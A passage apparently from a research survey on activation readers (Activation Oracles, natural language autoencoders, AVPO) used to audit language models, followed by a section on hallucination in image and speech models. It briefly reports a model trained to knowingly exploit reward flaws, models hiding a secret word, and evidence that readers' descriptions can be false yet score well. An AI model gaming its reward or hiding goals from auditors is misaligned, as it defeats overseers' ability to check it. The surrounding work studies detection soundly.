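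To test the mixture, they started with the system-prompt questions and added the other parts one at a time. Out of twelve combinations of model and test, ten had their best score with the full mixture, and the other two were within the margin of error. This comparison changes amount and variety together, so they ran a second one on Qwen3-8B with three training sets:

- 400,000 examples of the two kinds of question, with no text recovery
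- 400,000 examples from all three parts, of which 60 percent were text recovery
- the full mixture of a million examples

The second set did better than the first on most tests, although it had only 160,000 questions and the first had 400,000. The full mixture did best overall. Both amount and variety therefore seem to help, but the evidence for variety comes from one model and one added task, text recovery. That task may simply be useful, and adding a different one might not help.

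An experiment with sparse autoencoder features supports that caution. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 to have a language model explain features, then used roughly 45,000 good explanations as extra training data. The results were mixed, and they left this data out of the final mixture.

The benefit also depends on the model. On a test of biographical facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning, the readers for Claude Haiku 3.5 did about equally well with every mixture, while the reader for Qwen3-8B did much better as the mixture grew.

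More varied training data also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. When Gemma-2-9B was trained only on system-prompt questions, it scored 91 percent on one test of hidden knowledge at the best learning rate and 65 percent at the second best. With the full mixture, scores were fairly stable at all but the highest rate.

### Warm-up and forgetting

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses two training stages. The first, a warm-up on 469,000 short texts, trains only the adapter, and the task is to recover each text from its last activation. The second trains the adapter and the reader's LoRA matrices together on 951,000 question-answer pairs.

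The paper compares training on about 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 and 951,000 pairs. Scores generally rose with more data, and the largest set did best overall. There was no sign of the early levelling off seen with image projectors.

Leaving out the warm-up lowered every score, whether training used about half of the pairs or all of them. Scores fell further with all of them, which is surprising if the warm-up only brings vectors into range. In the speech experiments, a head start mattered less as later training grew. The difference may be because the warm-up covers nearly twice as many texts as the questions do, so it exposes the adapter to activations it would otherwise never receive. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of learning to recover text first.

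The paper also tests what happens when a reader learns a new kind of question. The scores again measure similarity in meaning to the correct answers, and all three readers used the same warm-up.

| Training on questions | Classification and summary | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and summary only | 0.314 | 0.143 |
| The same, followed by facts | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| All three kinds together | 0.314 | 0.361 |

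The reader lost much of its earlier skill when it was trained on facts last, but almost none when it was trained on everything together. The first job therefore carried over to new questions without further work, but training for the second had to include every kind of question at once.

Most of what a reader learns about how to answer questions, the second job, can also carry over from one target model to another. With LoRA matrices frozen after training on Llama's activations and only a new adapter trained for Qwen3-4B's, the reader scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 after full training. In the other direction, from Qwen3-4B to Llama, it scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 after full training.

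### Which data lessons carry over

The lesson about mixing tasks carries over most clearly. It appears in SALMONN, the readers for Claude and the forgetting experiment above. Researchers who retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B also found that a reader trained on tasks one after another forgot the earlier ones. They now recommend that other tasks make up at least 10 percent of the data at every stage.

The early saturation seen with images carries over only partly to activations. The same researchers saw most of their test-score improvement within the first tenth of training. But AOs still improved between 400,000 and a million examples, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports gains up to its largest training set. Learning one job quickly and a second more slowly would produce this pattern, although none of these experiments measures the two jobs separately in a reader. Text-recovery loss is a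 poor guide to when to stop training, because it keeps falling steadily as data grows, and the improvement may reflect only surface patterns in the text.

The speech experiments also showed that a few hours of matching recordings can help more than many hours of other recordings. For a reader, the closest match is on-policy data, text that the target model wrote itself. To predict the next words of a web page, a model mostly needs to know the words so far. The activation should also contain something about what the model is going to write when it is writing its own text, so a reader can learn more from it.

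The retraining researchers tried this and found only minor gains. They gained more by replacing the system-prompt questions with questions about how the target model's written reasoning would continue, chosen so that the text so far would not give away the answer. With the rest of the original recipe unchanged, this raised scores on many kinds of tests. The new questions also used the model's own text, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of that text from the effect of the question type. All their changes together, including those to the layers and the injection scale, made the readers much less vague but only slightly more capable.

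Someone who wants good transcripts of Fleurs can match the training data to it by recording or buying nine more hours of similar speech and having a person transcribe them. An auditor looking for a hidden goal can't get correct answers that way, so the reader has to learn from other activations. Training it on a varied mixture can make what it learns more likely to apply to the activations being audited.

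## What can serve as the correct description of an activation

Nobody can caption an activation the way people caption photographs or transcribe recordings, so researchers mostly take the training answers for an activation reader from the text that the target model was processing.

This substitution affects what the reader learns. Let $h$ be the activation, $q$ a question about it and $y$ an answer derived from the text. Training minimizes the average of $-\log p(y \mid h, q)$, so the optimal reader assigns each answer the probability $P(y \mid h, q)$, its frequency among the texts that produce that activation. The reader therefore learns to report the answer when the activation determines it, and to guess when the activation is compatible with several answers, because no training answer says "the activation doesn't show this". If the activation contains something that the text does not reveal,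 such as an unstated plan, no training answer mentions it.

### Answers from the text

The questions Pan and colleagues wrote for LatentQA are about an instruction the target model has received. In one item, the user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The assistant agrees, and the user then asks whether it would like to discuss any thought-provoking idea. The reader receives activations from this exchange and the question "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" The correct answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry".

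Items like this teach a reader to connect activations with what a model is about to do, which is close to what an auditor wants. But only the first half of this answer depends on the instruction. The rest would suit almost any lively conversation, so the reader also learns to produce filler.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), who retrained AOs on Qwen3-8B in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that this dataset encourages vague answers. They think the activations often don't contain the answer in an easily retrievable form, which pushes the reader to reconstruct the text or guess. They also object that the questions concern details of a prompt rather than the model's own reasoning.

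Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the replacement questions, which ask how the target model's written reasoning continues. It had to choose questions that could plausibly be answered from the activations up to that point, but it could not see the activations, so it had to guess. The new questions raised the AO's average test score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale adjusted for chance, and no other change helped as much. The answers cover only what the target model went on to write, so they can miss a secret that the model never writes down.

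The answer to a yes-or-no question contains no filler. Karvonen and colleagues made such questions from existing collections of labelled text. For the text "The city of Paris is in Italy", the question is "Is this statement true?" and the answer is no. Many collections contain only correct labels, such as the topic of a news story. For these, they used a wrong label half of the time, which gives questions like "Is this article about Sports?" for a story about chemistry.

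These labels are facts about the world or the text, which may differ from what the target model believes. This doesn't matter for Paris, because any current model gets its location right. But if the target model believes a popular myth, the label is still "no", so training pushes the reader to report the truth instead of the model's belief, even though an auditor would want to know the belief.

Text recovery needs no labels, but its loss compares the reader's answer with the exact wording of the text. A paraphrase that correctly identifies the subject scores poorly, and the loss weights "of" as much as a name. Using the words that follow the activation as the target comes closer to the model's own predictions, but on a web page a human chose those words, so they may differ from what the model predicted.

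### Answers from experiments on the model

Researchers can also get answers by observing the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained readers on the labels of SAE features. For example, if a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct answer is "city names".

They define the best label by a test. A second language model reads a candidate label $E$ and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token $t$ of a text $x$. If $a_v(x,t)$ is the real response of feature $v$ and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ the predicted one, the best label is

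$$E^{*} = \arg\max_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\, \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

The reader was trained on ready-made labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. On features it had not seen, its descriptions were slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels, with a correlation of about 0.45 with the real responses compared with 0.43. This is possible if the errors in individual labels are partly random, since training on thousands of labels would average out some of those errors.

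Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found the quality of these labels so uneven that they used a language model to filter out the vague and poorly supported ones. Another model had inferred each label from the texts that most activate the feature, so the label is a hypothesis about the feature. It also describes only the inputs that activate the feature, not the feature's effect on what the model writes.

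A feature is also only part of an activation. In the autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained, about 80 features were active on each token, and a full description would have to combine and weigh them all. When they added feature labels to an AO's training, the AO became much better at describing features but did not surpass GPT-5 mini, which was given only the activating texts.

Li and colleagues also used the measured results of interventions as training answers. They ran the target model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced an activation with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the output changed. The reader learned to predict the result. In another task, it predicted whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if "Hint: B" were removed. These answers are true of the model's computation regardless of anyone's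 beliefs about it, which makes them the most trustworthy substitutes for a correct description. But they exist only for questions that an experiment can settle, and knowing that an activation affects the output doesn't tell us what it represents.

Another approach is to construct texts whose design determines what an activation contains. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fills the slots of a fixed template, for a story or a marketplace, and a program works out what an activation at a given position can hold. If a description makes a claim about a slot that the model has not yet reached, the claim must have been invented. This makes it possible to check every claim in a description exactly, but only for very artificial texts.

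### How a natural language autoencoder learns without answers

An NLA avoids the need for a correct description by testing each description instead. A description is good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. One training step in the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The target model reads a text, and the program saves an activation $h$ from layer $l$ and scales it to length 1.
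2. The verbalizer, which started as a copy of the target model, receives $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes several descriptions.
3. The reconstructor, which started as a copy of the target model's first $l$ layers, reads each description $z$ without seeing $h$. A learned linear map with a bias turns its last vector into an estimate of the activation, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.
4. Both models update their weights to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

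The loss and the fraction of variance explained are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. For example, if guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The two models learn in different ways. The reconstructor does ordinary regression, with a description as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer can't learn like this, because it outputs words. A tiny change in its weights usually leaves the words as they were, so the reconstructor's error gives no smooth signal about which way to adjust them. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement, with the negative of the error as its reward $r$. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm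 that compares the descriptions of the same activation with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first has a positive $A$ and becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the other two stay about the same. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's way of writing from changing too much.

This procedure doesn't work if it starts with a fresh copy of the target model, which has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and responds with nonsense. In some early runs the FVE rose anyway, but the descriptions turned into garbled text that only the reconstructor could use.

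Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about". One text, about a Korean political purge in 1519, breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". The first point in Opus's summary is that the name of the dynasty needs to be completed. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training steps adds roughly the same amount.

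Opus sees the text but not the activation, so an NLA also starts from answers based on the text, plus Opus's guess about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly web pages for the warm start because a web page contains no AI assistant whose motives Opus could speculate about.

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, but warm-started it on LatentQA questions and surrounding words instead of summaries. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Chalnev took this as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good. Classifying the activations with simple linear probes was more accurate than classifying them from the descriptions.

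### Why a false description can score well

Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires a description to be true or even readable. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, and a reconstructor that has learned the same swap. The rebuilt activations are as good as before. More generally, if AV is the verbalizer and $\pi$ is any reversible way of rewriting texts, then

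$$\mathcal{L}(\pi \circ \mathrm{AV},\; \mathrm{AR} \circ \pi^{-1}) = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{AV},\, \mathrm{AR})$$

so a systematically false description scores exactly as well as a true one. Anything that favours truth has to come from outside the loss. The warm start and the penalty on drift may help. So may the fact that the reconstructor starts as a language model, in which a text about dogs already produces activations related to dogs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same objection in philosophical terms. A sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

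Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so little of the information can depend on the exact wording. This is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't rule out the swap of cats and dogs, because these rewrites would preserve a false statement's meaning.

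Zhang and Turner tested how much the finished descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6 percent of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

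In the most revealing version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. Given a text about a textile workshop, for example, it invented a list of materials and a medieval Portuguese origin for the craft. Another Claude model judged what share of the claims in the NLA's descriptions fitted the text.

| | Accurate summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
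| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although nearly everything it wrote was false. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's descriptions less true. The loss explains why training removed the sentence about Carthage but not the false claims. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can be as informative as a true one.

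However, the falsehoods may have contributed less than the table suggests. Even when Claude was making things up, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a lot for rebuilding the activation. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a few true words may account for most of the FVE, with the false claims having little effect. Either way, a high FVE is poor evidence that the rest of a description is true. The experiment used one small model, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often, although its FVE was lower.

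*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) changes the loss. Under squared error, the reconstructor does best by predicting the average of all the activations that fit a description. Two descriptions that fit quite different sets of activations can therefore earn the same reward if the average and the expected error match. Chen's Flow-NLA models the whole set of activations that fit a description, and rewards descriptions that make the real activation likely. With Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary NLA training and limited the growth of unsupported details and bad writing. Flow-NLA would still not penalize the swap of cats and dogs, because the swap leaves the likelihoods unchanged too.

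### Recovering the text first

Zhao and colleagues keep the original text as the standard but change how they score the reader's output. In their method, AVPO (activation verbalization through preference optimization), the reader first reconstructs the original text from an activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from that reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction lacked the information or the second model failed to use it.

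The reader first learns text recovery in the usual way, with every token counting equally. Then it writes eight versions of the text for each activation, and each version $\hat x$ of the original $x$ gets a score:

$$R(x, \hat x) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

For $G$ and $D$, a language model that sees only $\hat x$ answers one question about the gist of the original text and one about a detail, and a judge compares the answers with the original. $A$ is the F1 score for names and numbers, which combines the share of those in $\hat x$ that are right with the share of those in the original that appear in $\hat x$.

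This last term penalizes made-up details. Suppose the original text states that the Directors Guild of America held its awards on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host, and we count the guild, the day, the year and the host as one item each. If a version gives the right guild, the right year and a wrong host, two of its three items are correct and they cover two of the original four, so its F1 is 0.57. Leaving out the host raises F1 to 0.67. Training on word-by-word prediction does not reward leaving out a name in this way.

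From the eight versions, Zhao and colleagues pick a better one, $z^+$, and a worse one, $z^-$. They train the reader by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the reader in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the better version gains probability relative to the worse one. The process then repeats with new versions from the improved reader. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B reading its own activations, and the last column shows the best earlier method, the reader from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

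| | Before DPO | After four rounds | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist | 0.415 | 0.593 | 0.454 |
| Detail | 0.500 | 0.624 | 0.531 |
| Outputs with heavy repetition | 0.6% | 28% | not applicable |
| Average length in words | 27 | 49 | not applicable |

Comparing better versions with worse ones is essential. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on the better versions alone raised the gist score only from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of DPO, which uses the comparison, raised it to 0.334.

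The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rewards and judged the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what this judge scores highly. A test with a different judge suggests that much of the gain is real. On 250 harmful requests, a kind of text absent from the training data, the score for recovering what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

But the reader got worse at things the reward seldom measured. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, it gave the right sex 96 percent of the time before DPO and 70 percent afterwards, the same as a model with no information about the patient. Its accuracy on age, within two years, fell from 49 to 27 percent. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, the F1 score for names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.228. Rewarding gist and detail alone lowered it to 0.211, so adding the term $A$ only made the drop smaller.

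The reward also doesn't measure repetition. For Mistral-Small-24B, the share of heavily repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-word sequences are repeats, rose from 0.3 to 56 percent. Zhao and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the information is preserved, which is reasonable when another model reads the text but less so when a person does.

### Which answers the objectives would reward

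The Taboo game provides one case for comparing all these objectives. Someone writes "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" to a model that is hiding the word "tree", and the model replies without revealing it. A person reading an explanation of the activation would want to learn that the model has "tree" in mind and is withholding it. The table shows which answer would get the maximum score under each objective.

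| Training objective | Answer with full marks |
|---|---|
| Question about a system prompt | None, because the secret is in the weights and not in an instruction |
| Yes-or-no question about the text | "No" to "Is this text about sports?" |
| Surrounding words | "This is a demand, not a request" |
| Question about the model's next words | A description of the evasive reply |
| Label of an SAE feature | "References to trees", if someone picks the right feature |
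| Result of an intervention | Whether the reply changes when the activation does |
| NLA | Any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation |
| AVPO | The user's message |

Only the feature label and the NLA could reward the word "tree" directly, and the NLA does so only in proportion to the share of the activation's variance that the word explains. If the secret accounts for 1 percent of the variance, naming it can raise the FVE by at most 0.01. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and the secret could easily be in that part. The safest way to get a high FVE would be to copy out the original text, since the first layers of the target model would turn it back into almost the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting the descriptions to about 500 tokens and using longer texts, but the descriptions still sometimes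 quote the text.

Readers can still learn more than what their training objective rewards. The AOs of Karvonen and colleagues were not trained on answers about secrets, but they named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. An NLA also revealed that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, was doing so knowingly. But these successes depend on generalization, which the training neither measures nor directly improves.

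The obvious alternative is to reward good explanations directly, which Bauer and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The judge checked whether an answer was specific, added some insight, addressed the question and avoided obvious errors. It also applied a swap test, in which the answer should change when the reader gets an activation from a very different text. Some scores improved and others fell, and the researchers were not confident that the resulting reader was more useful. The main obstacle was that the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. A better judge would help with vague or irrelevant answers, but it would have no better way to determine what an activation means than the people who wrote the criteria.

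## Why image and speech models describe what is not there

An image or speech model hallucinates when it makes a claim that its input does not support, such as reporting a chair in a picture that has none or a sentence in a silent recording. Anyone can catch such an error by looking at the picture or playing the recording.

The encoder may fail to capture a detail, the projector may lose it, or the language model may receive it but not use it. The model may also answer from its language prior, which is the answer it would produce from its text training and the prompt alone. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so to find the cause, researchers have to measure what each part of the system contains or change one part at a time.

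### Following a detail through the model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder and the projector, then compared the probes with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions. As a blind baseline, they gave the same questions to the language model Vicuna, without an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

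| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Model's answer | No image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| Counting | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | not reported | 25 |
| Relative position | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 25 |

For birds and dogs, the projector loses three to five points of accuracy and the language model loses more than fifty. Only 0.17 percent of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds, so the language model may never have learned which visual features go with which name. The projector probe had an easier task, because it trained on labelled pictures of every breed. A larger language model closes some of the gap. In the related model LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31 percent with 7 billion parameters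 to 49 percent with 34 billion, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 87 percent.

Chandhok and colleagues' results count against their claim that the encoder is to blame for the poor results on position. The model's answers were more accurate than the probe's, and the language model did no better than chance without an image, so the encoder's output must contain more information about position than the probe found. The probe used an average over all patches, which discards much of the information about where things are. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), probes on the encoders of three models recovered the coordinates of points in charts with 100 percent accuracy, while probes on the language models' layers never did as well.

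### When the encoder is at fault

Replacing the encoder is a more direct test. With the SigLIP encoder, Santillana's small model for security screenshots never read an eight-digit hexadecimal address correctly. A probe on SigLIP's output identified single digits 61 percent of the time. If errors on different digits are independent, the probe would get all eight right only about 2 percent of the time ($0.61^8 \approx 0.019$), so even a perfect projector would have had little usable information about the full address. With the encoder from Qwen2-VL-2B and the same language model, training data and number of training steps, the system read 81 percent of addresses correctly.

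That result comes from a single run, and the new encoder came with its own module for merging neighbouring patches. Replacing that module with a different projector did not reproduce the gain. So the fault lay somewhere before the language model, but the encoder may not be the only cause.

Giving the language model more detail can increase hallucination. When Santillana cut each screenshot into four tiles, the probe's per-character accuracy rose from 61 to 86 percent on one field and from 62 to 79 percent on another. The model trained on tiles still read neither field correctly, but it stopped declining to answer, and its hallucination rate rose to 86 percent. A probe shows what an ideal reader could extract, which may be far more than a trained projector and language model learn to use.

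### When the projector is at fault

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output. If the network rebuilds a patch badly, the projector may have lost what that patch showed. They used photographs in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer to a question. LLaVA answered wrongly more often when the network made larger errors in that region, but not when it made larger errors elsewhere. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18". The correct digit was 8, and patches showing it were among the ten that the network rebuilt worst.

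This is a correlation, and a cluttered picture could be hard both to rebuild and to answer questions about. The method also can't distinguish lost information from a failure of the rebuilding network. In Qwen2.5-VL, rebuilding errors had no clear relation to wrong answers. Its projector replaced about 90 percent of each image's nearest neighbours, but a search for birds of the same species worked better afterwards. The top five results included a match 26 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A projector can therefore rearrange vectors without losing the information that matters, and Chandhok and colleagues' probes suggest that the loss of information at this stage is usually small. A projector can also keep a detail but encode it in vectors of such large magnitude that the early layers barely process them.

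### When the language model doesn't use what it receives

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared image models with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The models did much worse than the readout, often close to chance, although the visual information remained accessible in all their layers. Fine-tuning the language model improved the results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. Learned prompts of up to ten vectors helped little, so the wording of the question was not the main problem.

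Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in four model families without any training. They used attention in deep layers to find the relevant part of the image, then masked the input to highlight it. This couldn't have worked if the models had never received the visual evidence.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Zhang then tested six models on 83 questions for which one model's prediction had hardly changed. Probes on the models' encoders detected the blur with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, but the models' top answers changed only 2 to 11 percent of the time. Zhang concludes that the encoder registers the change and the language model does not pass it on. But Zhang selected these questions because the prediction was stable, and a blurred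 dog is often still recognizable as a dog. A probe can detect blur without detecting the detail that the question asks for, and a model whose answer doesn't change may be answering correctly.

### When the language prior overrides the picture

An experiment can separate the prior from poor perception by keeping the picture fixed and changing only the question. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Prompts Override Vision* with a benchmark called HalluScope. For a baseball scene with no cap in it, they ask about something present (a bat), something absent and unrelated (a statue), and something absent but plausible (a baseball cap). A fourth question assumes there is a cap and asks which logo is on it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. A correct response to the fourth question rejects the assumption.

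| Model | Present | Absent, unrelated | Absent, plausible | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The drop in the third column may be partly perceptual, since a plausible object often resembles something that is in the picture, as a helmet resembles a cap. The last column is better evidence because it keeps the same picture and object as the third and changes only the wording. LLaVA-1.5 usually says there is no cap when asked directly, but with the other wording it almost always invents a logo for the cap.

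In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pressured newer models with prompts such as "I am certain there is no" followed by the name of an object in the picture. On a scale where 100 means no errors at any level of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91, GPT-5.2 scored 85 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81, compared with 62 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 22 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These errors may come from deference to the user rather than from what the model learned about which objects occur together.

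Another approach compares a model's output with and without the picture. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the two outputs were more alike when LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly (a KL divergence of 0.46) than when it answered correctly (1.20), as we would expect if the language model's prior dominates the wrong answers.

Their evidence that the encoder is not at fault is much weaker. On the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, its encoder alone judged whether the object was present with 83 percent accuracy. But the reported precision of 83.7 percent and recall of 98.3 percent imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of these questions, so always answering "present" would have been nearly as accurate. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15 percent of the time. This experiment therefore suggests that the encoder was at fault when LLaVA-1.5 invented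 objects.

The prior may also matter less for some kinds of claim. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) measures the prior with a null image and concludes that it does not drive false claims about attributes. The strength of the prior was unrelated to the error rate for materials, but the correlation between them was 0.42 for colours, which fits that conclusion less well.

The causes can also overlap. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that models align visual vectors too closely with text, which adds a linguistic bias to the vectors and hides fine detail. In that case, the language prior distorts the visual vectors before the language model begins to answer.

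### Questions about absent objects

POPE, the standard test since 2023, tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. Its usual version has six questions about each of 500 photographs from the COCO collection, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the collection, or because they are likely to occur with what is in the picture.

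Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they miss objects and how often they report absent ones. Venhoff and colleagues list an accuracy of 69 percent for the first LLaVA. It recognized 97 percent of the objects that were present, but its precision of 62 percent implies that it also reported about 59 percent of those that were absent. Venhoff and colleagues' own system, with a fixed language model and a single trained matrix, scored 73 percent, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 87 percent.

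POPE can no longer separate good models from one another. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked its labels by hand in *RePOPE* and found that 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth among 17 models. *SpecLook* (2026) reports 234 POPE answers that its system gave from a single view of the image and that were wrong under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous.

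For captions, the usual measure is CHAIR, which counts invented objects:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

If a caption names a dog, a ball, a tree and a bench, but the image has no bench, its CHAIR score is 0.25. CHAIR usually relies on COCO's labels, and a model can lower its score by writing shorter captions that mention only obvious objects.

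### Blind controls

A blind control repeats a test with the image, sound or activation removed or swapped, to see how much the answer depends on it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. Models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluations often add, most models described such details 90 to 100 percent of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal findings.

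Without images, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six benchmarks. This ratio isn't corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50 percent with images would keep half of its accuracy by choosing at random. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the radiologists and every leading image model in the comparison, which guessing can't explain. A high score on that benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

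Swapping the image is a stricter control, because the model still receives a normal picture. *Readout Blindness* (2026) compares accuracy with the right pictures to accuracy when each question is paired with another question's picture, and calls the difference the grounded gain. A model that scores 70 percent with the right pictures and 60 percent with shuffled ones has a grounded gain of 10 points.

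Silence and noise are natural blind controls for speech models, since the correct transcript is empty. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found entire invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper produced in 2023, more often for speakers with long pauses. Models that describe general sound also make mistakes like those found with POPE. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) found that these models captioned audio about as well as specialized systems but did poorly when asked whether a particular sound was present. Both results come from older models, so they are better evidence of what kinds of errors occur than of how common they are now.

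### Training a model to decline

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at the image when the question already suggests the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, make this exact. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

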